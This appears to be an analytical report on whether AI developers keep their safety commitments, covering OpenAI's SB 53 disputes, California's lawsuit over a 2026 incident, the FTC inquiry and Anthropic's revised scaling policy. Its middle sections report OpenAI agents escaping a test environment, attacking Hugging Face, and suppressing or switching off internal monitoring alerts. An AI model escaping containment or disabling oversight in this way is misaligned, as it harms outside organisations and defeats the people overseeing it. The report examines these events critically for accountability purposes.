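In May 2026 the court heard a video deposition from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Murati said this was incorrect and that she did not believe he was telling the truth when he said it. She also said that, by autumn 2023, Altman had "not always" been candid with her.

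Murati can testify to what Altman told her, but she can only infer what he believed at the time, and he might have misunderstood the lawyers. Her testimony fits what Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who voted to dismiss Altman, had said. But Sutskever testified in 2025 that much of the material in his long memo to the directors, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying, came from Murati. Their accounts are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each had seen something different.

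If Murati is right, the incident matters outside the company, since an executive who wrongly thinks lawyers have approved a shortcut may sincerely assure the public that the company followed its process. Sandberg's deposition in the New Mexico case raised a similar problem, because she did not know whether Facebook had carried out basic checks.

The nine jurors rejected Musk's claims after less than two hours because they found he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not show that jurors believed Altman or disbelieved Murati. They did not need to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and even a finding on that would not have settled whether Altman told Murati the truth. Her account remains sworn testimony that no court has accepted or rejected.

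### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It legally requires a kind of commitment that AI developers had previously made voluntarily. The act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These duties concern catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

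The central provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under that framework and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

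The developer chooses most of the rules. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the risks of using a model inside the company, but it does not limit how dangerous a model may be or specify which safeguards are sufficient.

Violations of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, carry penalties of up to $1 million each, depending on severity, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general enforces these penalties. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and added an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception covers only misleading statements, so a developer that sincerely misreads its own framework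 might escape a charge of misleading the public but still be liable for not complying.

### The February allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it had revised in April 2025. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by skipping safeguards that the framework required at that level.

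These safeguards protect against misalignment, meaning here that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its rules in a table, and the dispute arises from where one condition appears in the entry for High cybersecurity capability.

| Column | Content | Mentions long-range autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
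| Capability threshold | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important security flaws by itself | No |
| Risk | Cyberattacks become more common, and a model could evade OpenAI's own controls | Yes, for the second risk |
| Safeguards | Security controls, protection against misuse, and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | No |

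Read alone, the safeguards column requires misalignment protection for any High model that OpenAI uses widely inside the company. OpenAI said it had meant to require this only for a High model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the existing wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify future versions.

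OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The safeguards are meant to address the risks in the neighbouring column, where the danger of a model evading OpenAI's controls does depend on autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a High model has long-range autonomy, which would add little if every High cybersecurity model already needed those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review posted on the forum LessWrong when the framework came out, concluded that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, but called the text unclear. The reviewer distrusted OpenAI and was writing ten months before the dispute, so had no reason to make excuses for the company.

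Other readers disagreed. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This objection is stronger because it holds whichever reading is right. OpenAI had rated the model High and knew it had to apply the rule. It announced its interpretation on the day the rule would have constrained it.

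OpenAI's reading also made the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. It told Nolan that those tests had not shown such autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

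The outside test results in the system card are mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one test by Irregular, an AI security company.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but it assumed so because it could not rule it out. This brought in safeguards against outside misuse. It had no definitive evidence about long-range autonomy either, but there it made the less cautious assumption that the capability was absent, which avoided the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI conceded that its internal monitoring, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not have met the standard for those safeguards, though it thought the monitoring suggested that the model had little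 tendency towards misalignment.

The alleged violation is uncertain because the Preparedness Framework may not have been legally binding in February. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document and named it as its framework under SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law.

The defence became harder to reuse that summer, after OpenAI models attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and reportedly worked for days on their own. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asking where the safeguards were now that the models' autonomy was plain. Those were later models, so their behaviour does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging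 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed.

### The September allegation over missing risk tiers

The document OpenAI published in May covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any of the four categories for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

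OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks. It had published assessments of these models under that framework. For cyberattacks, the missing tier may matter little. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical", and the company's definition of Critical is almost word for word its definition of Tier 3 in the newer document, so anyone who read both could work out the tier.

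The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI wrote about alignment and monitoring when it announced Astra, but readers could not tell which tier it thought the model had reached.

Whether OpenAI had promised to tell them again depends on wording, this time that of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company says there that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of its loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so the complaint about that category is weak. It promises to publish "details" of its assessments when a model launches, but doesn't say that these will include a tier.

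Yet OpenAI also writes in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it made such an estimate for Astra under this framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its result. If it did not, it needs to explain why the framework describes the estimate as current practice. OpenAI might answer that its published material on alignment was an adequate summary, and a court could agree.

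OpenAI now also faces a lawsuit from California and an FTC inquiry, but the Midas Project is a private group and both of its accusations remain unproven. Its accusations rest mostly on public documents that anyone can compare, unlike the claims about Altman's candour.

### Promises interpreted by their author

In the pledge of computing power and both SB 53 disputes, OpenAI made a promise in general terms and later explained it in a way that fitted what it had done. The explanations may be sincere, but an opportunistic developer would give the same ones, so they do little to show whether OpenAI is sincere or opportunistic.

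Keeping a vague promise is weak evidence of a developer's honesty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic, and that honest developers keep a certain promise 95% of the time and opportunists 40%. If the promise is clear and the developer keeps it, the regulator's confidence that the developer is honest should rise from 50% to about 70%. Now suppose the wording lets any developer explain away nine out of ten breaches. Opportunists then appear to comply 94% of the time and honest developers 99.5%, so apparent compliance raises the regulator's confidence only to about 51%. An honest developer therefore gets almost no credit for keeping a vague promise.

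The wording of the Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by examining which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows. OpenAI also decides most doubtful cases itself. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards and decides whether the framework covers a model, and top management can reject the group's recommendations.

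A precise threshold does not solve the problem if the developer can decide when it applies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of such disputes, describes a rule that xAI published in August 2025. The rule barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models.

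Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, much as an independent board writes American accounting rules. She also presents the opposing view of Dean Ball, a policy writer. He thinks AI is changing too quickly for legislators to lock in technical standards, and he sees SB 53's flexibility as a strength. Ball may be right about who should write the standards, but that does not mean a company should decide what its own standards meant once a dispute begins.

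When a contract term remains ambiguous, American courts have long often interpreted it against the party that wrote it, because that party could have made it clear. SB 53's duties on frameworks include no such rule. If they did, a developer would have good reason to correct unclear wording as soon as a reader pointed it out.

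## OpenAI's safety assurances after the Hugging Face attack

In the disputes over SB 53, OpenAI could argue about what its own rules meant. Its assurances that it tested dangerous models under control left less room for argument, because an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) either stays inside its test environment or escapes. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its assurances had misled the public.

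### Before and after the attack

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete tests of their hacking ability. They left an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

California alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI's later account is hard to reconcile with that assurance, because the company says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint, the state alleges that about 700 agents took roughly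 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour.

OpenAI had claimed less in February, when it conceded in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its internal monitoring reviewed activity only after it happened. A specialist who read that would have expected some delay in catching an escape, unlike a customer who had heard only about constant oversight.

Missing an attack of this size is strong evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was poor. Suppose, hypothetically, that an outsider was 80% confident beforehand that the monitoring was good, and thought that good monitoring would miss such an attack 5% of the time and poor monitoring 80% of the time. After the miss, their confidence should fall to 20%. This drop concerns OpenAI's competence and doesn't show whether OpenAI believed its own assurances.

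The company's account of the damage grew over the following months. On 21 July it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". Altman called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). By the end of the month OpenAI had found that the agents had affected more outside organisations than it first reported (ThaiCERT, 2026, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*). In August Axios reported that the company had seen warning signs weeks before the attack. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

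Investigations of computer attacks often widen as staff read more of the logs, so outsiders should treat each new total as a minimum. For the same reason, a growing account does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group. The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", meaning it thinks they are true but does not claim first-hand knowledge. No court has ruled on these allegations.

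The table pairs the assurances that the state calls misleading with the facts it sets against them.

| OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges | Basis for the allegation |
|---|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI's own account of how it found out; the state's account of the signs |
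| Its test environments were strong enough to stop models breaking out and doing damage | Hundreds of agents reached the internet, and OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | The figure of 80 is OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office |
| It monitored its models robustly | OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for, and agents compromised its own systems | The state's reading of the framework; OpenAI has disclosed the internal compromise |
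| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI removed protections from experimental models, broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence of danger | The state's allegation |

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The events are fairly certain, since a company gains little by inventing its own failures, but the state's account of what OpenAI knew is much less certain. The words "ignored or missed" could describe a competence violation, or an integrity violation if staff understood the signs while the company kept promising constant oversight.

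The allegation about removing protections is also weaker than it sounds. Testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses every request, so removing the safeguards is defensible if the test environment contains the model. Removing them made OpenAI's assurances about containment more important, because containment was then the main protection for everyone else.

The figure of 80 incidents also needs careful interpretation. Without the total number of tests, it could represent one test in a hundred or one in a million. The incidents may range from a brief connection to the internet to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The figure also includes only the incidents that OpenAI found, so if its monitoring missed half of all incidents, the true number would be about 160.

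The dates of the incidents matter more than their number in judging OpenAI's honesty. An assurance of strict control could have been sincere before the first escape, but it would be very hard to defend after the twentieth if the people making it knew about the earlier ones. Judge Mathew relied on this kind of sequence in New Mexico's privacy case against Facebook. California would likewise need to compare the dates of OpenAI's incidents with the dates of its statements.

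### Two legal theories

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on the statement. A verdict for California might therefore show that the assurances were misleading without showing that OpenAI lied. The jury in New Mexico's case against Meta went further and found the deceptions wilful.

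The other theory is public nuisance, which Judge Biedscheid also applied to Instagram. The state has to show that OpenAI's testing unreasonably endangers the public, and it could succeed even if every assurance had been accurate. OpenAI could object that the known attacks harmred particular organisations and that a nuisance is usually a continuing condition. The state's reply is that OpenAI is still testing such models and that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk. The state also has a useful precedent in a 2017 California appeals court decision, which upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous.

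Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged nuisance, give up profits from the practices and pay civil penalties. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's caption does not list any.

Headwaters Wire gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations, as in New Mexico. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If a single misleading statement counted as one violation for each of California's roughly 39 million residents, each defendant would owe about $97 billion. These figures are not forecasts, but they range from an amount that would be trivial for OpenAI to one that could ruin it.

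### How far the state relies on OpenAI's record

In the first eight paragraphs of the complaint, where Bonta lays out the case, he accuses OpenAI of "time and again prioritizing growth and rapid development over safety and accountability". His evidence there is the Hugging Face attack, similar incidents that came to light later, and OpenAI's response to his investigation. Those paragraphs do not mention the company's exit agreements, its pledge of computing power or the 2023 board's complaint about Altman's candour.

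This may be sensible, because the older episodes are mostly about employment terms and internal dealings, and a court might see citing them as an attack on the company's character. Earlier escapes are directly relevant to whether OpenAI knew its test environments were weak.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his 30 September subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If this is true, the incidents OpenAI has disclosed are weaker evidence about its safety, because the company may have chosen the less serious ones. But the lawsuit came 47 days after the subpoena, and companies often negotiate for longer than that over what a broad subpoena covers.

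### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since the attack, and that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

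Other developers have reported incidents too. Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The groups allege in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cases in which their models had acted without human control.

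Pusateri's point is a good defence against the charge that OpenAI was unusually reckless, but a weaker one against the charge of deception. If every major laboratory knew that agents were hard to contain, OpenAI presumably knew too, so it had less excuse for assuring people that its tests were under strict control. Calling the problem a shared technical challenge also presents it as a competence violation, whereas Bonta describes a company that knew the danger and put growth first.

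### The federal inquiry

The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House. The agency is examining possible unfair or deceptive practices but has not publicly named every company or the conduct in question. The existence of an investigation does not mean the agency has found wrongdoing.

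Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

Two invented statements show how this would apply. "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be deceptive and is close to what Crawford and Sobel call cheap talk. "Our agents cannot leave the test environment" is a factual claim, and a company that had never properly tested the environment would have no basis for it, even if no agent had yet escaped. xAI's untested denial in the Dutch case had the same weakness.

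It is harder to settle whether such claims matter to consumers. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care how OpenAI tests its unreleased models. A hospital that gives an OpenAI agent access to its records has much more reason to care, because an agent that can escape a test environment might also exceed its permissions in the hospital's systems. The FTC could also argue that the testing was unfair, which requires no false statement. It would have to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the testing's benefits.

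Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Curi's account from a person familiar with the matter. The marketing materials could show whether the companies used safety claims to sell their products, and staff's knowledge at the time could emerge from the incident records. The same person said the FTC planned to make top executives testify. The agency also intended to ask for information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and whose independence some critics dispute.

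If the FTC finds deception, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it, as it did with Facebook between 2012 and 2019. The FTC's first action might therefore do more to make future false assurances expensive than to punish past ones.

### OpenAI's attempts to repair trust

OpenAI has taken several steps in response to the attack. A step is better evidence of honesty if the company took it voluntarily, if taking it would hurt a dishonest company, and if outsiders can check that it happened.

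| Step | Voluntary? | Costly? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the attack | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Publishing independent reports on it | Apparently | Depends on the evaluators' freedom | Depends on their access |
| Delaying a model launch | Apparently | Depends on lost sales | The date, but not the reason |
| Pausing training | Apparently | Little | Hardly |
| Asking for a stronger SB 53 | Yes | Little so far | Yes |
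| Appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board | The choice of person, but not the seat | Possibly | The appointment, but not his influence |

Hugging Face had told OpenAI about the attack, so OpenAI probably could not have kept it quiet for long. OpenAI still accepted that its own models were responsible, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its cooperation in the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Delangue could check OpenAI's account against his own company's systems, so his praise is stronger evidence than OpenAI's description of itself as transparent, but he could not check its account of attacks on other organisations. Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that other AI executives were calling for more detail three days after the announcement, so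 OpenAI made some of its later disclosures under pressure.

Disclosure also harmed OpenAI, because California is now using the company's admissions against it. That makes the admissions more believable, but it gives OpenAI and its competitors a reason to admit less next time. A regulator that wants companies to be candid has to punish concealment more heavily than reported incidents, as the federal sentencing guidelines do.

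Independent reports can add to this if the evaluators saw the original logs and could publish criticism without OpenAI's approval. An evaluator who saw only what the company selected could write an accurate report based on incomplete facts, much as PwC did when it assessed Facebook's privacy controls.

OpenAI postponed a model launch after the attack. A developer can lose customers by launching late, but developers also postpone launches because a model is not ready, and outsiders cannot easily tell such a delay from one made for safety. OpenAI then announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. Six days is short enough that an opportunistic developer could have done the same, and the public could not see whether training had really stopped. The pause may still have been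 useful if staff spent it fixing the monitoring, but then the evidence of improvement would be the repaired monitoring.

In August, OpenAI asked legislators to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The request may be sincere, because companies can change their minds after a serious accident. But OpenAI's letter isn't binding, and a stricter law would also bind its competitors, so supporting one puts it at less of a disadvantage than accepting the same duties alone. A better test will be whether OpenAI still supports the changes once legislators draft them, especially any that would require developers to report escapes during testing. Outsiders can check this through public hearings and lobbying records. OpenAI could also adopt those duties before the law requires them.

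### A new director and the agreement behind the seat

The appointment of Paul Christiano to the OpenAI Foundation's board is the most interesting of these steps. While at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback. He left in 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control.

His seat exists because of an agreement OpenAI made with Bonta in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public mission against profit. Bonta, who oversees charitable assets in California, could have challenged the plan but agreed not to in return for commitments about control and safety. The Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee could stop the release of a model. The Foundation also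 had a year to ensure that at least two of its own directors, including the committee's chair, were not on the company's board.

The agreement required OpenAI to fill the seat, but not to choose Christiano. A company that only wanted to comply could have picked someone with no expertise in AI safety or no history of criticising developers. Christiano has a reputation to lose if he defends poor safety work, and his resignation in protest would harm OpenAI more than a lesser-known appointee's. His appointment is therefore a more credible signal than the training pause.

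The value of Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board depends on what he can do there. The other directors can outvote him, and even a majority may not be enough, as the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 showed. Outsiders cannot see whether Christiano gets full reports of incidents or whether management follows his advice.

Critics doubt that the agreement is working. In a press release, the Economic Security Project called on Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments and whether its structure protected it from conflicts of interest. Teri Olle, whose group belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, said Bonta needed to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI". In October 2026, a year after the agreement, critics published a report card on it. Private groups can grade what is public, such as who sits on the board, but they have no right to see the safety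 committee's records.

Bonta has better access, and his lawsuit suggests that he is dissatisfied too. A year after he accepted the Foundation as a safeguard on the company's conduct, he sued them both. He can use the lawsuit to demand the Foundation's internal records, including any that show what its safety committee knew about the escapes before July.

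## Anthropic: a dropped pause commitment and a doubted call to slow down

The main complaint against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is that it withdrew a commitment, whereas California accuses OpenAI of giving assurances that were misleading when it gave them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop developing more powerful AI if its safeguards fell behind. Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and critics doubted his motives.

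### The wording before and after

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, described levels of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous (Anthropic, 2023). The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell short of the level its models required, and promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic prepared for the British government, calls this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and says the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

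The table compares that version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last one before the change; the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which made the change; and the July 2026 revision.

| Version | When Anthropic says it would pause or delay | How rivals' conduct affects this |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | Hardly at all, except in an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless rogue state |
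| May 2025 | If it cannot put the required safeguards, or equivalent interim ones, in place | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its close rivals can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match | It decides whether the promise to delay applies |
| July 2026 | As in February, and it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in February |

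In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make its own acceptable. By 2025 a footnote let it consider rivals' conduct as an exception, and in 2026 the exception became the general rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The safeguards already in place did not change.

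Anthropic's remaining promises to delay do not cover the situation that worries it most, when at least one close rival is careless. If Anthropic had four close rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of showing that its safety measures are strong, the chance that all four would do so would be 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24%. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions for a delay are met, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

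### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause commitment is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. Developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace, while Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported.

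In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said its danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that they posed little risk, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It added that governments had acted slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards might be beyond any single company, since a RAND report says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

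Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

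This seems to me the best argument for the change, because a commitment that makes bad news very damaging to a company gives its testers a reason not to find any. The argument is also awkward for Anthropic, because if the pressure was that strong, outsiders should put somewhat less weight on the company's earlier statements that its models were below those thresholds.

### A broken promise or an open revision

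A company that finds a promised safeguard doesn't work should replace it, so changing a commitment is not misconduct in itself. Whether a change breaches trust depends mostly on what the company had led people to expect and whether it warned them before acting differently.

Anthropic can say it warned people that the policy might change, since every version included a procedure for revising it. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons before any model had triggered a pause. Karnofsky argues that people should judge a revision on its merits, because a company that expects condemnation for every change will be afraid to admit mistakes.

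In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that Anthropic nevertheless broke promises people had relied on. He quotes an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks this reassurance made it more acceptable for them to work there.

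Mowshowitz also sees a pattern. Anthropic employees had earlier told people that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, those people heard that it had never promised not to.

The published wording is beyond dispute. Habryka's account of private conversations is one person's unsworn recollection, but Karnofsky supports part of it. He acknowledges that it was easy to get the impression that the company had made a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

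The revision procedure is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but a poor answer to the charge that it let people overestimate how binding those rules were. American contract law calls a promise illusory if the person making it can cancel it at will, and courts generally won't enforce one. Anthropic's procedure was more demanding than that, but the company still controlled it. Suppose someone in 2023 thought there was a 50% chance that the commitment would still be in force when needed, and an 80% chance that Anthropic would honour it if so. They should have put the chance of a pause at 40%, but if they had assumed the commitment was permanent, they would have put it at 80%.

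Anthropic's mistake was closer to a competence violation if it sincerely believed in 2023 that it could keep the commitment, but it was an integrity violation if senior staff expected to abandon the commitment and let colleagues describe it as binding. The public evidence does not settle which happened. In Schweitzer and colleagues' money game, people forgave a partner who had let them down much more readily than one who had also lied, which suggests why the difference matters for Anthropic's new commitments.

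The critics also give Anthropic some credit. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right, though he wants the company held accountable for the broken promise. Mowshowitz considers an open change more honest than a silent breach later. Anthropic's conduct also compares well with OpenAI's in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI kept its wording and announced a convenient interpretation on the day of the release, whereas Anthropic's clearer wording made its retreat easier to see.

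Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected present harms. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety". If she is right, the old commitment deserved less credit even while it was in force.

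### Smaller revisions

An earlier change looks more suspicious than the dropped pause commitment because of its timing. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders" from stealing a model. These are employees who have access to the systems that run the model or can request it. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

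Anthropic said that few employees could carry out such a theft and that they added little to the risks in question. Karnofsky says some people had thought the standard covered technical staff with authorised access, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be sound, but a company that relaxes a standard days before having to meet it gives people reason to suspect that it could not have met the original.

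Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes added checks. In April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Other changes reduced checks. In July, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. Anthropic keeps the old versions online and marks the changes in most of the recent ones, so outsiders can check what changed without relying on the company's summary.

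Other AI companies have also reversed published restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually dropped bans on military uses of their AI.

### The pirated books

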